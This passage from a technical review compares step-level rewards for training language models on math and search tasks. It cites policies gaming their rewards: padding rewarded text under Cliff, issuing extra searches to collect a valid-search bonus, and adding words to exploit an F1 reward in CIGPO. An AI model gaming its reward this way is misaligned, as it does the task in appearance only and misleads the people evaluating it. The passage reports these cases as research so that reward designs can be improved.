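PACR needs no extra samples. Yoon and colleagues turn its step gains into a reward in two ways. Dense-PACR rewards each step according to the size of its log gain. Sparse-PACR gives the whole solution one extra reward, equal to the share of its steps with a positive gain. Because Sparse-PACR ignores the size of gains and losses, a solution with nine tiny gains and one large loss gets a bonus of 0.9, the same as a solution with nine large gains and one tiny loss.

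Yoon and colleagues report that adding PACR to outcome training made the reward level off after fewer sampled solutions and improved results on several benchmarks. Only Dense-PACR tests whether credit for individual steps helps. Sparse-PACR doesn't identify which steps the policy should repeat, so any benefit from it must come from ranking whole solutions more finely, for instance when all the solutions in a group are wrong.

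### SHAPE and what its parts contribute

In 2026, Ai and colleagues compared their method, SHAPE, with GRPO and their own implementation of MRT. They trained three models on the same mathematics data for up to 360 steps. SHAPE estimates each potential from eight completions of at most 16 tokens each, so, like MRT, it measures the chance of answering correctly with almost no further reasoning. The table shows average accuracy on the five tests that Qu and colleagues used, with the average number of tokens per solution in brackets.

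| Starting model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1% (6,111) | 51.9% (4,632) | 54.7% (4,165) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6% (5,416) | 57.1% (4,238) | 59.4% (3,765) |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% (9,650) | 74.2% (8,295) | 77.5% (7,404) |

SHAPE scored 2.6 to 3.8 points higher than GRPO and used about 30% fewer tokens on the two smaller models and 23% fewer on Qwen3-4B. MRT was more accurate than GRPO on only one of the three models. This casts some doubt on the small gains that Qu and colleagues reported, although the two teams' implementations may differ.

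The length discount appears to explain only part of the shortening, because MRT has no length penalty yet used 14% to 24% fewer tokens than GRPO. SHAPE saved roughly another 10%. On hard problems, some of GRPO's solutions reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens, which Ai and colleagues attribute to repetitive loops. Such solutions were rarer with MRT and almost disappeared with SHAPE, which accounts for some of the saving.

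Besides using the step gain and the length discount, SHAPE splits solutions at tokens where the policy is most uncertain and gives such tokens more weight in the update. Ai and colleagues removed or changed these parts one at a time on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Without the uncertainty-based splits, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell only from 37.1% to 36.8%. They describe the drop from removing the token weights as notable.

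The most informative of these tests replaced the length-dependent discount with a constant 0.9. Every solution has the same number of segments, so a constant discount doesn't penalize length. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 36.5%, still 1.8 points above GRPO, and solutions were about a fifth shorter than GRPO's. Most of SHAPE's advantage on AIME 2024 therefore doesn't depend on penalizing long segments. No run removed the discount, and none kept the token weights while dropping the step gain, so it is unknown how much of the advantage comes from the step gain alone.

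The comparison with GRPO may also overstate SHAPE's benefit on DeepScaleR, where its gain was largest. Ai and colleagues don't list the models' scores before training in their main results, but Qu and colleagues measured DeepScaleR at 42.8% on AIME 2024 before further training. After GRPO training, Ai and colleagues measured it at 38.6%, even though they allowed longer solutions in testing. They capped solutions at 8,192 tokens during training, which may have hurt the model on hard problems. The two teams' test settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but part of SHAPE's 7-point lead on that test could come from avoiding damage that GRPO caused.

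Ai and colleagues sampled about 1,000 answers per test. The difference between two models' scores on one AIME test therefore has a standard error of up to 2.2 points, nearly as large as some of the gains. SHAPE beat GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and test, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. However, Ai and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and one lucky run would raise a model's scores on all five tests.

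The improvement also carried over to programming, which was not part of the training. SHAPE scored 2.3 to 3.2 points higher than GRPO on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. This makes it less likely that the policies had only learned habits specific to mathematics tests.

### A teacher that marks the first mistake

A teacher can also give feedback on steps without estimating the chance of success. In *Cliff*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a larger model as the teacher to find the first mistake in each wrong solution. The teacher first solves the problem itself. If its answer matches the reference answer, it uses its own solution as a guide for judging the policy's attempts. Otherwise, training on that question uses plain GRPO.

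The algorithm penalizes a wrong solution from the first mistake onwards, as GRPO does, but gives the text before the mistake an initial score of zero. It then subtracts the average score over all tokens in the group. Suppose two of eight solutions are correct, all eight have the same length, and each wrong one makes its first mistake halfway through.

| Part of the solution | GRPO | Cliff |
|---|---|---|
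| Correct solution | +1.73 | +1.52 |
| Wrong solution, before the mistake | −0.58 | −0.22 |
| Wrong solution, from the mistake onwards | −0.58 | −0.79 |

The sound first half still gets a small penalty, although the abstract describes its advantage as positive. Han and colleagues also tried giving it a positive reward. At the highest setting, average solution length grew from 1,506 to 1,959 tokens and accuracy fell from 65.7% to 64.0%, perhaps because the policy learned to pad the rewarded part.

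Cliff's feedback is coarser than a step gain. In the ten-step solution with a dropped sign at step six, Cliff penalizes steps six to ten equally, while a step gain can single out step six. Before the mistake, Cliff gives a restatement of the question the same credit as a key insight. But step gains fail when the teacher is strong enough to solve the problem from any starting point, while under Cliff such a teacher can still recognize an error.

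Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini with three teachers: Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B and a stronger model that they don't name. As a control, they also had the teacher judge only whether each solution was correct. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Policy | Teacher | GRPO | Teacher judges whole solution | Cliff | Cliff without reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
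| Qwen3-4B | Unnamed model | 61.7% | 62.4% | 65.7% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | 61.7% | 61.2% | 64.6% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 62.0% | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | Unnamed model | 49.8% | 49.9% | 51.7% | 51.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | Qwen3-32B | 49.8% | 50.2% | 51.5% | 49.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | Gemma 3 27B | 49.8% | 49.9% | 50.9% | 48.3% |

Cliff improved on GRPO by 1.1 to 4.0 points. (The 7% gain in the abstract is relative and also covers programming.) A verdict on the whole solution made almost no difference, so the benefit came from locating the mistake and not just from involving a larger model. Imitating the teacher was less effective, and Qwen3-4B reached only 58.2% after on-policy distillation from Qwen3-32B.

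The location of the first mistake doesn't have to be exact. Han and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in 50 wrong solutions. Given a correct reference solution, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B were off by three to four sentences on average, and the unnamed model by 1.2. When nobody checked the teacher's own answers (last column of the table), the unnamed model remained useful, but the two open models lost most of their benefit with Qwen3-4B and fell slightly below GRPO with Phi-4-mini.

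### How much of the gain comes from step rewards

These results can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies used different starting models, training data and tests. Han and colleagues didn't compare Cliff with any method based on step gains. It is more useful to compare each method with its own baseline, taking into account everything else that changed between the two.

| Study | Largest policy trained with step rewards | Gain over outcome reward in points | Other differences from the baseline |
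|---|---|---|---|
| Setlur and colleagues | 9B | More than 7 | Verifier trained on about 6 million completions |
| Qu and colleagues | 1.5B in the main tests | 0.9 to 1.1 | Extra sampled answers; training from the middle of solutions |
| Ai and colleagues | 4B | 2.6 to 3.8 | Extra sampled answers; length discount; token weights |
| Han and colleagues | 4B | 1.1 to 4.0 | A much larger teacher reads the solutions |

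Extra computation is the hardest of these differences to dismiss, since GRPO also tends to improve when it can compare more solutions per question. Ai and colleagues found that measuring SHAPE's potential across eight segments took 17% more training computation than using a single segment, so a fair baseline could use roughly 17% more computation to generate additional solutions. For Cliff, the baseline would need as much additional computation as a model with about 30 billion parameters uses to solve each problem and read the attempts. Han and colleagues approximately matched the amount of training data, but not the computation.

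The gains partly fit the theory of shaping. The version of MRT that Ai and colleagues tested meets the conditions of the invariance theorem, so it can help only by making learning less noisy, and it was no more accurate than GRPO on two of three models. SHAPE and the process advantage verifiers break those conditions and gained more. The useful part of a step reward may therefore be the part that changes what the policy learns. But SHAPE also differs from MRT in its token weights, so a better test would be to run SHAPE with undiscounted gains and a terminal potential of zero.

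The other open question is how model size affects the benefit. Qu and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning on their 7-billion-parameter model because it would have taken too much compute, so they trained it only to imitate its own best solutions. Setlur and colleagues used a 27B policy for search but not for training. Larger models might benefit less because they recover from more of their mistakes, or they might benefit more because they write longer solutions to harder problems.

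## Training experiments on search and tool use

Most recent experiments with likelihood-based gains train search agents rather than models that solve mathematics problems. A retrieved passage can sharply change the probability of the reference answer within one turn, which a line of algebra rarely does. In *IG-Search*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about the father of Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology. Passages that named Maximilian Wundt made each token of the answer about 5.6 times as likely, on average, as unrelated passages did. Search questions also tend to have short answers, such as a name or a date, which a teacher can score with little compute and which can be worded in fewer ways.

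Most of these studies use the same seven public datasets. Natural Questions (NQ), TriviaQA and PopQA mainly contain single-hop questions, which one good search can answer. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle contain multi-hop questions, which require facts from several pages. Researchers report either exact match, which is the share of answers identical to an accepted one, or F1, which gives partial credit for shared words.

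### What TIPS gained over PPO and GRPO

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on NQ and HotpotQA for up to 500 updates, then tested them on all seven datasets. The table shows average exact match.

| Model | Training method | Single-hop tests | Multi-hop tests | All seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | PPO | 49.7% | 27.9% | 37.3% |
| 7B | GRPO | 43.6% | 17.3% | 28.5% |
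| 7B | TIPS | 50.7% | 34.9% | 41.7% |
| 3B | PPO | 48.3% | 16.5% | 30.2% |
| 3B | GRPO | 43.3% | 21.5% | 30.9% |
| 3B | TIPS | 48.3% | 22.5% | 33.6% |

On the 7B model, TIPS scored 4.4 percentage points higher than PPO. The abstract gives this gain as 11.8%, relative to PPO's score. F1 rose from 45.1% to 51.2%. On the 3B model, TIPS scored 2.7 points higher than GRPO, the better of the two baselines.

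Nearly all of TIPS's gain over PPO with the 7B model came from multi-hop questions, which fits the idea that turn rewards help with credit assignment. The 3B results are less clear. TIPS matched PPO on single-hop questions and scored only 1 point higher than GRPO on multi-hop ones. It had the highest average because each baseline was weak on one kind of question.

The baselines may also have been weaker than they needed to be. Liang and colleagues list scores for Search-R1, an earlier agent trained only on whether its final answer was correct, in a very similar setting, with the same training datasets and seven tests, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and three passages per search. Starting from the same 3B model, Search-R1 scored 33.6%, the same as TIPS. A 7B version scored 40.8%, less than 1 point below TIPS, although it started from the base model and not the instruction-tuned one. Differences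 in prompts and training length could affect this comparison, but it suggests that a well-tuned outcome reward can achieve most of what TIPS achieved.

To keep GRPO from collapsing, Xie and colleagues gave it half of PPO's learning rate and capped its gradients at 0.0001, compared with 1 for PPO. These settings put GRPO at a particular disadvantage, so its low scores are weak evidence of how well it can do on these questions.

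TIPS also used more computation than PPO in the 7B comparison. Its responses averaged 1,607 tokens, compared with 810 for PPO, although at 3B its responses were shorter than PPO's. Each TIPS update took 108 seconds, compared with 63 for PPO, and teacher scoring accounts for only about 15 of the 45 extra seconds. The longer responses may include more searches, which would help most with multi-hop questions.

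### Other models and a harder test

TIPS also outperformed PPO on three other models. The PPO scores below are calculated from the relative gains that Xie and colleagues report.

| Model | PPO | TIPS | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.1% | 48.4% | 3.3 | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.3% | 45.4% | 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.1% | 40.3% | 10.2 | 34.0% |

Llama gained the most, but it also had the lowest PPO score. The choice of starting model often mattered more than the step reward. For example, Qwen3-4B trained with plain PPO outperformed the 7B Qwen2.5 model trained with TIPS.

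The team also tested its agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions with a fixed collection of documents.

| Model | PPO | GRPO | TIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.2% | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.8% | 2.7% | 9.4% |

None of these small agents is good at the task, but TIPS came first in every row. Its lead over the next-best method was only three or four questions on the two Qwen2.5 models and about 22 on Qwen3-4B. Xie and colleagues point out that the TIPS-trained Qwen3-4B also did better than a 32-billion-parameter version of Search-R1, which scored 4.1%. But Qwen3-4B beat that score with plain PPO too, so the difference comes mostly from the starting model.

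### How large the turn rewards should be

In a separate test, Xie and colleagues adjusted the shaping weight α during training to keep the average size of the turn rewards within a chosen range. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1. The table shows the relative change in exact match compared with PPO.

| Average size of turn rewards | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.05 | +1.4% | 0% (crashed) | 0% |
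| 0.05 to 0.3 | +7.3% | +11.9% | +11.4% |
| 0.3 to 1.0 | −3.4% | +3.1% | 0% |

The middle band worked best for all three models. Its gains are identical to those in the main results, which used a fixed α, so this row may repeat the same runs. Very small rewards made TIPS almost the same as PPO, and the 7B model crashed in that setting. This suggests that the medium rewards helped keep the 7B model's training stable.

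### Alternatives to the step gain

Xie and colleagues also compared the step gain with three other turn rewards on the 7B model. The first gives a small bonus for each valid search. In a variant, the bonus is larger if an accepted answer appears in the passages, but the team doesn't report results for it on this model because training with it often collapsed. The second uses a language model of the same size as the policy to judge each search for correctness, efficiency and clarity. The third is the history-maximum variant of TIPS, which never penalizes a turn.

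| Algorithm | Turn reward | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 28.5% |
| GRPO | Bonus for valid searches | 30.4% |
| GRPO | Model judge | 28.2% |
| PPO | None | 37.3% |
| PPO | Bonus for valid searches | 29.5% |
| PPO | TIPS | 40.9% |
| PPO | TIPS, history maximum | 35.2% |

TIPS scores 40.9% here but 41.7% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the difference comes from a second run, gaps of around 1 point could be noise.

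The bonus for valid searches lowered PPO's score by nearly 8 points. A useless search earns the same bonus as a useful one, and no later penalty cancels it, so the policy can increase its reward by searching more. The team tested the model judge only with GRPO, so the judge's low score doesn't show how it would compare with TIPS under the same algorithm.

The history-maximum variant scored 2 points below plain PPO. Xie and colleagues suggest that ignoring harmful turns throws away useful information.

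IG-Search gives almost the opposite result. Its reward is the answer's average log-probability per token after the real passages, minus the same quantity with random passages from other questions. It gives this reward only to the tokens of the search query. Liang and colleagues shrink negative rewards to a tenth, because full penalties led the policy to stop searching. With full penalties, a 3B model scored 39.1%, compared with 43.0% with the reduced penalties and 40.3% with no step reward. Removing the penalties entirely was also worse than reducing them.

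The two methods' results probably differ because the methods pass credit between turns differently. In TIPS, a query receives credit for later turns as well as its own, so a search that lowers the teacher's chance of the correct answer incurs no net penalty if the next search restores it. In IG-Search, the penalty stays with the query that caused it, so the easiest way to avoid penalties is to search less.

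Other details of IG-Search mattered almost as much. Replacing the random passages with an empty context lowered accuracy to 40.3%, the same as with no step reward. Ignoring rewards between −0.5 and 0.5 raised accuracy by 1.4 points, partly because questions the model can already answer from memory produce misleading gains. Applying the reward to every token of the solution instead of only the query lowered it by 1.7 points. Simply rewarding the change in the answer's probability therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement.

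### Results from IGPO, IG-Search and A²TGPO

The largest reported gains come from IGPO. Wang and colleagues trained agents that could use Google search for up to ten turns, with 16 rollouts per question. They ran GRPO and IGPO with the same settings and reported average F1 on the seven datasets.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 32.3% | 51.9% |
| Step gains only | 34.4% | 52.8% |
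| Both (IGPO) | 47.6% | 58.7% |

With the same settings on the 7B model, PPO scored 51.5% and GSPO, a variant of GRPO, scored 52.0%. The team also compared IGPO with published search agents, the best of which scored 53.9%, but took those scores from other papers. The comparison under shared settings is more reliable, although the same settings may not suit every algorithm equally well.

Training on step gains alone worked slightly better than training on final answers alone. This is less surprising given that IGPO uses the policy as its own teacher. A policy that finds evidence until it is confident in the correct answer will usually give that answer. But combining the two rewards added 13 points over either one alone on the 3B model, much more than in any other study discussed here. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger effect on the small model to the many groups of rollouts in which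 every attempt earned the same reward.

They didn't include DAPO, which discards these groups and samples more. In Chen and colleagues' tests of A²TGPO on Qwen3-4B, DAPO raised the multi-hop average from GRPO's 46.0% to 46.7% and the single-hop average from 55.0% to 56.3%, without rewarding individual turns.

Besides comparing IGPO's step gains only within the same turn number, A²TGPO makes two changes to how training uses them. It divides the sum of later gains by the square root of the number of terms, so that early turns don't get larger updates just because more turns follow them. It then allows larger policy updates for turns with high gains and smaller ones for turns with low gains. Chen and colleagues report average improvements over existing reinforcement-learning methods of 1.75 points on multi-hop questions and 1.69 on single-hop ones, across three starting models. (Their averages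 appear to give more weight to larger datasets. The simple mean of GRPO's four multi-hop scores on Qwen3-4B would be 42.0%, not 46.0%, so these averages aren't comparable with those in the other studies.)

IG-Search has the best-controlled comparison. Liang and colleagues built it on AutoRefine, an agent that summarizes the retrieved passages after each search. AutoRefine's reward depends on its final answer and on whether its summaries contain the reference answer. Over three training runs per method on the 3B base model, IG-Search averaged 43.0% exact match and AutoRefine averaged 40.5%. The difference is statistically significant in a test across the seven datasets (p < 0.01), but the same training runs produced the scores on every dataset, so the test is weaker evidence about new runs than the p-value suggests.

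On 7B models, IG-Search averaged 47.6% across seven tests when it started from the base model, and AutoRefine averaged 45.5%. The instruction-tuned version of IG-Search averaged 47.9%, only 0.7 points above GiGPO, a method without a teacher that compares the actions different rollouts take from the same situation. GiGPO scored higher than IG-Search on Bamboogle (68.9% against 56.0%) but lower on the other six tests. Bamboogle has only 125 questions but counts as much in the average as tests with thousands.

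IG-Search also searched more selectively than AutoRefine. On single-hop questions, it averaged 1.3 searches, compared with 2.0 for AutoRefine, while both averaged slightly more than two on multi-hop questions. The step reward added about 6% to training time.

### How step rewards prevent collapse

Several of the baselines broke down during training. In the 7B experiments by Xie and colleagues, GRPO's accuracy on the training questions collapsed between updates 320 and 350 and never recovered. PPO stalled after about 400 updates. Its performance on held-out multi-hop questions fell partway through training and only partly recovered. TIPS improved steadily and settled at 55% to 60% exact match on the training questions.

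TIPS therefore helps this model partly by making it more stable. PPO drifted most on multi-hop questions, where TIPS also had its largest lead. The paper lists lower variation across random seeds as something to test, but doesn't give the number of seeds or the spread of results.

Dou gives the most detailed account of a collapse. The CIGPO experiments used 1,000 HotpotQA questions for training, allowed up to three turns, and gave a reward of −2 for an answer in an invalid format.

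| Updates | GRPO: F1 | GRPO: invalid format | CIGPO: F1 | CIGPO: invalid format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.0% | 21.1% | 42.9% | 31.5% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 90.5% | 43.2% | 4.4% |
| 150 | 0% | 100% | 47.1% | 6.6% |
| 200 | 0% | 100% | 51.8% | 12.3% |

By the end of training, every GRPO rollout received a reward of −2. Because the rewards within each group were identical, the policy could not recover. CIGPO's policy kept learning because its reading turns still earned different rewards. The two methods performed equally well after 50 updates, so CIGPO's advantage came from continuing to learn after GRPO had broken down.

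Collapse was unusually likely in this experiment because each group had only two rollouts, so two invalid answers removed the signal. A larger group would more often contain at least one valid answer. Dou acknowledges this, and also suggests that any varied reward for intermediate turns might prevent the deadlock. A run with random turn rewards could have tested this. CIGPO also rescaled step gains separately from the final reward and increased their weight during training, and no experiment separated the effects of these changes from the effect of the step gain itself. Each method had only one training run.

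Although CIGPO's F1 rose, its exact match peaked at 24.2% after 100 updates and fell to 15.0% after 200. The final reward used F1, so the policy could get most of the credit for an answer that contained the right words plus some extra ones.

Even larger groups often contain no correct rollout early in training. Liang and colleagues sampled five rollouts per question and found that all five failed on about 58% of the training questions at the first update and on 10% at update 200. Step gains should therefore help most at the start of training, or on questions that stay hard throughout.

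### IGPO in an independent comparison

The studies so far come from the teams that developed the methods. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) instead compared four existing methods in one code base. The four included Search-R1, which rewards only the outcome, and their version of IGPO, which rewards each step by how much it raises the likelihood of the correct answer. They trained each method on 9,000 multi-hop questions and measured exact match on five of the usual datasets. They also varied the starting model and whether the agent writes its searches as structured JSON calls (the Hermes format) or in simple tags.

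| Starting model | Search format | Outcome reward | IGPO | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Hermes | 49.5% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Tags | 42.4% | 42.9% | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hermes | 45.2% | 33.8% | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Tags | 39.6% | 38.1% | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | Tags | 45.5% | 29.7% | −15.8 |

IGPO was ahead in only one of the five settings, by half a point. The outcome reward had the highest score of all four methods in three settings. GiGPO led in one, and Tree-GRPO, which compares rollouts that branch from a shared beginning, led in another.

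Zhao and colleagues suggest that IGPO failed on the base model because a weak model's probabilities give little information about whether a search was useful. This can't be the whole explanation, because IG-Search worked on a smaller base model with a reward based on the same kind of probability, and Wang and colleagues found their largest gain on their smallest model. The IGPO agent trained from the 7B base model searched once per question, so it may have settled early on a poor strategy.

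The test also used a modified version of IGPO. Unlike the original, this version used differences in log-probability and rescaled the turn rewards separately from the final reward. The methods had different learning rates, which the researchers chose to keep training from collapsing.

The final rewards also differed. Search-R1's was based on exact match, the test metric, while IGPO's was based on F1. CIGPO's results show that the two measures can move in opposite directions during training. Some of IGPO's deficit could therefore come from its final reward rather than its step gains, although this is unlikely to account for gaps of 11 and 16 points.

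Missing documents affected scores more than most differences between methods did. The 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many of these studies use lacked the evidence for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. The agents still answered some of these correctly from memory, so training rewarded searches that couldn't have helped. Adding the missing documents raised scores by 2 to 6 points for all four methods.

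When Zhao and colleagues instead removed the unanswerable questions, IGPO ranked first. It beat the outcome reward by 1.0 points with one version of the corpus and 1.8 with the other, though two tables in the paper are inconsistent about which version gave which result. Step gains plausibly work well under this condition, since the reward can only identify a good search if the corpus contains the evidence. TIPS and IG-Search both used the 2018 corpus and trained partly on HotpotQA, so missing evidence may have affected their results too.

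IGPO also did better than the outcome reward when agents could make more searches. These runs used Qwen3-8B, with the same search limit in training and testing.

| Maximum number of search turns | Outcome reward | IGPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.5% | 49.1% |
| 8 | 44.3% | 45.2% |
| 16 | 37.9% | 42.2% |
| 32 | 43.3% | 44.9% |

This pattern fits the argument that turn rewards matter more when an agent takes more actions before it receives an outcome. But both methods were most accurate with a limit of four searches, so neither benefited from the extra ones.

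With that limit, the IGPO agent usually made three searches, while the outcome-trained agent made about two. On 2,000 held-out questions, about 40% of the documents the IGPO agent retrieved had already appeared in its earlier searches, compared with 4% for the outcome-trained agent. The IGPO agent was still more accurate on these questions, at 66.1% against 64.0%, so the redundant searches mainly made it less efficient.

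IGPO could also be unstable. Step rewards can keep a group's rewards from becoming identical, but they don't prevent every kind of collapse. When the team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five passes over the 9,000 questions, the best checkpoint scored 14.6% with IGPO and 46.3% with the outcome reward. With one pass over 45,000 different questions, the scores were 38.6% and 43.3%.

Ordinary training settings had similarly large effects. Doubling the batch size from 32 to 64 questions lowered IGPO's score on Qwen3-8B from 49.1% to 44.1%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with simple tags, the same change raised the outcome reward's score from 39.6% to 44.9%. Both changes are larger than the gain Xie and colleagues reported for TIPS on the 7B model. A comparison that tunes these settings for only one method, or reports only one run, can easily produce a gain of a few points.

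### Higher accuracy or steadier training

IG-Search offers the clearest evidence that rewarding step gains can raise an agent's final accuracy. It pulled ahead of AutoRefine after about 40 updates, and its lead kept growing. AutoRefine still finished with a respectable score, so the difference isn't explained by a collapse in its training. The gain was 2.5 points and depended on several adjustments to the reward. Liang and colleagues chose these settings using NQ and HotpotQA, which were also two of the seven tests.

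For TIPS and CIGPO, steadier training explains much more of the benefit. Stability is still useful because a collapsed run wastes computation and stops the policy from learning further. But developers can also stabilize training with larger groups, more varied questions or a different learning rate, and neither study compared its step reward with a baseline tuned equally for stability.

All of these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and all the agents either searched or chose documents to read. The reference answers were usually a few words long, so the results provide little evidence about tasks with many acceptable solutions. Xie and colleagues leave programming and mathematics to future work.

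## What the step rewards track, and how models exploit them

Rewarding step gains helps training only if better steps usually have higher gains. Several teams compared gains with other signs of quality, such as a correct final answer, and found that the two agree on average. Individual gains can still be wrong, and training can lead a policy to write text that earns a high reward despite poor reasoning.

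### Gains in correct and incorrect solutions

Yoon and colleagues had several open models, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, write one solution to each of a large set of reasoning problems, then computed the log gain of every step. Steps with a positive gain made up a larger share of correct solutions than of wrong ones. GPT-5 then sorted the correct solutions into coherent ones and ones that reached the answer through faulty logic or irrelevant steps. The share of steps with a positive gain was higher in the coherent group.

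Part of the first result follows from how the gain works. The last steps of a solution usually state its answer, which raises the probability of the correct answer if the solution is correct and lowers it if the solution is wrong. The second result avoids this problem because both groups end with the correct answer. But each model wrote only one solution per question, so both results compare solutions to different questions. Hard questions may lead to more flawed reasoning and fewer steps with a positive gain, even if the gain is unrelated to the quality of the reasoning on any single question.

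In a third test, Yoon and colleagues drew random pairs of steps, each pair from the same correct solution, and asked GPT-5 which step mattered more for reaching the answer. GPT-5 picked the step with the larger gain significantly more often than chance. In one example, a line introduces Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients. That line has a log gain of 4.83, so it made the correct answer about 125 times as likely. The routine algebra around it gained far less. This is the best of the three tests because the question is the same for both steps. However, a step that only computes the final number would also have a large gain and look important to a judge.

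Dense-PACR uses the size of a gain, while Sparse-PACR only counts positive gains. If the size is informative, Dense-PACR should produce better models. It did for all three models that Yoon and colleagues trained, by 1.6 to 2.3 points on average over five tests. Much of this lead came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. On the other four tests, Dense-PACR was 1.1 points ahead with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 0.4 ahead with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and about half a point behind with Qwen3-4B.

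Dou made a similar comparison for CIGPO, the agent that reads documents, using 3,972 test solutions from four points in training. A solution's total gain is the sum of the log gains of its reading turns. This sum excludes the final answer, so stating the correct answer can't raise the total.

| Outcome | Solutions | Mean total gain | Mean number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,811 | 4.06 | 1.5 |
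| Partly correct | 390 | 3.28 | 1.4 |
| Wrong | 1,251 | 2.10 | 1.3 |
| Invalid format | 520 | 2.97 | 2.0 |

Correct solutions gained almost twice as much as wrong ones. Dou warns that easier questions may explain this, and a simple calculation shows they could. Suppose half the questions have one document that states the answer. The agent gains 4 on these and answers 90% correctly. On the other half, it gains 2 and answers 10% correctly. Correct solutions then have a mean gain of 3.8 and wrong ones 2.2, even though the gain can't be used to tell which of two solutions to the same question is better.

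Solutions with an invalid format raised the teacher's chance of the correct answer more than wrong solutions did, so finding evidence and formatting an answer are partly separate skills. The invalid solutions also took more turns and had the lowest gain per turn of the four groups. Because the policy earns these gains even when its output is unusable, Dou suggests excluding malformed turns from the reward.

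Individual gains also varied widely around the averages, from −17 to +29 during training. A gain of 29 makes the answer about four trillion times as likely, and a few values this extreme can dominate a batch of updates.

Ai and colleagues measured how strongly a segment's gain in potential predicted a correct final answer, separately for segments that started at low and high potential. The slope was about 0.65 for segments that started at 0.25 or below and about 0.55 for those that started high. A gain of 0.1 therefore went with a rise of roughly 6 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer.

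If the potential were an exact forecast of success, the rise would be 10 points. The actual rise should be somewhat smaller because eight short completions give a noisy estimate and the potential leaves out later reasoning. Ai and colleagues interpret the steeper slope as evidence that progress from a poor position is worth more. Different amounts of noise in the two groups could also produce a difference this large.

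### Gains over successive searches

IG-Search measures a search's gain by comparing the passages the search returned with random passages from other questions. Liang and colleagues found that, from the first training update onwards, the gain was largest for the first search and smallest for the third. The table shows the gains after training, in log-probability per answer token.

| Question type | First search | Second search | Third search |
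|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 1.18 | 0.24 | |
| Multi-hop | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.31 |

On single-hop questions, the first search made each answer token about 3.3 times as likely as random passages did, and the second added little. On multi-hop questions, the second search added about three quarters as much as the first. A useful measure should show this pattern. But the agent decides when to stop, so a third search happens mainly on questions the first two didn't settle. Some of the decline across successive searches may therefore come from harder questions rather than from later searches adding less.

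Liang and colleagues argue that a policy exploiting the reward would raise the gain equally at every position, so the curves for the three searches would converge. The curves stayed apart, but that would also happen if the policy exploited the reward only in its first search. IG-Search's queries also returned passages containing the reference answer more often than the queries of two agents trained without step gains. This evidence is more independent because it doesn't use the model's probabilities, although a passage containing the answer also tends to produce a large gain.

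### Good steps with negative rewards

A turn can get a negative reward even when its search succeeds. Xie and colleagues give an example from TIPS in which a detailed query returned results containing the correct answer, *Watchmen*. The reward was negative because the teacher gave the answer a lower probability after reading the results than after reading the question alone. They note that the reward was small and may have been noise.

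Liang and colleagues give an example with a clearer cause. Asked when the Eiffel Tower was completed, the model gave the correct answer, 1889, a probability of 0.84 even with random passages in its context. Its own search returned a correct passage that also mentioned 1887, the year construction began, and the probability fell to 0.66. The gain was −0.24, even though the query was good and 1889 was still by far the most likely answer.

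IG-Search avoids such penalties by ignoring all gains between −0.5 and 0.5. This also discards some real progress. During training, the average gain of a second search rose only to about 0.32, so many useful follow-up searches probably earned no step reward. The Eiffel Tower and *Watchmen* cases are hand-picked, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

Distillation rewards, which don't measure the change in the chance of a correct answer, can also be wrong. *TRAC* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied a distillation reward equal to the teacher's log-probability of each token minus the policy's. The teachers were Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and the policy was the 8-billion-parameter base model.

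The teachers gave high average rewards to some logically flawed solutions and low ones to some valid solutions. Wu and colleagues suggest that the teachers couldn't judge some problems or failed to recognize valid alternative strategies. A step gain is less prone to the second error because it doesn't depend on how likely the teacher was to write the step. Neither reward is reliable if the teacher can't solve the problem.

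TRAC reduces the teacher's influence where it seems unreliable. It multiplies each token's reward by three weights between 0 and 1:

- **Expertise.** The weight is low if the teacher is uncertain while reading the reference solution. This takes one pass over the text and kept 97% of the performance of a version that measured the teacher's accuracy by sampling.
- **Discrimination.** The weight is zero for a correct solution that the teacher finds less likely than the average wrong solution to the same question. It is also zero for a wrong solution that the teacher finds more likely than the average correct one.
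- **Confidence.** The weight is low at tokens where the teacher considers many continuations plausible.

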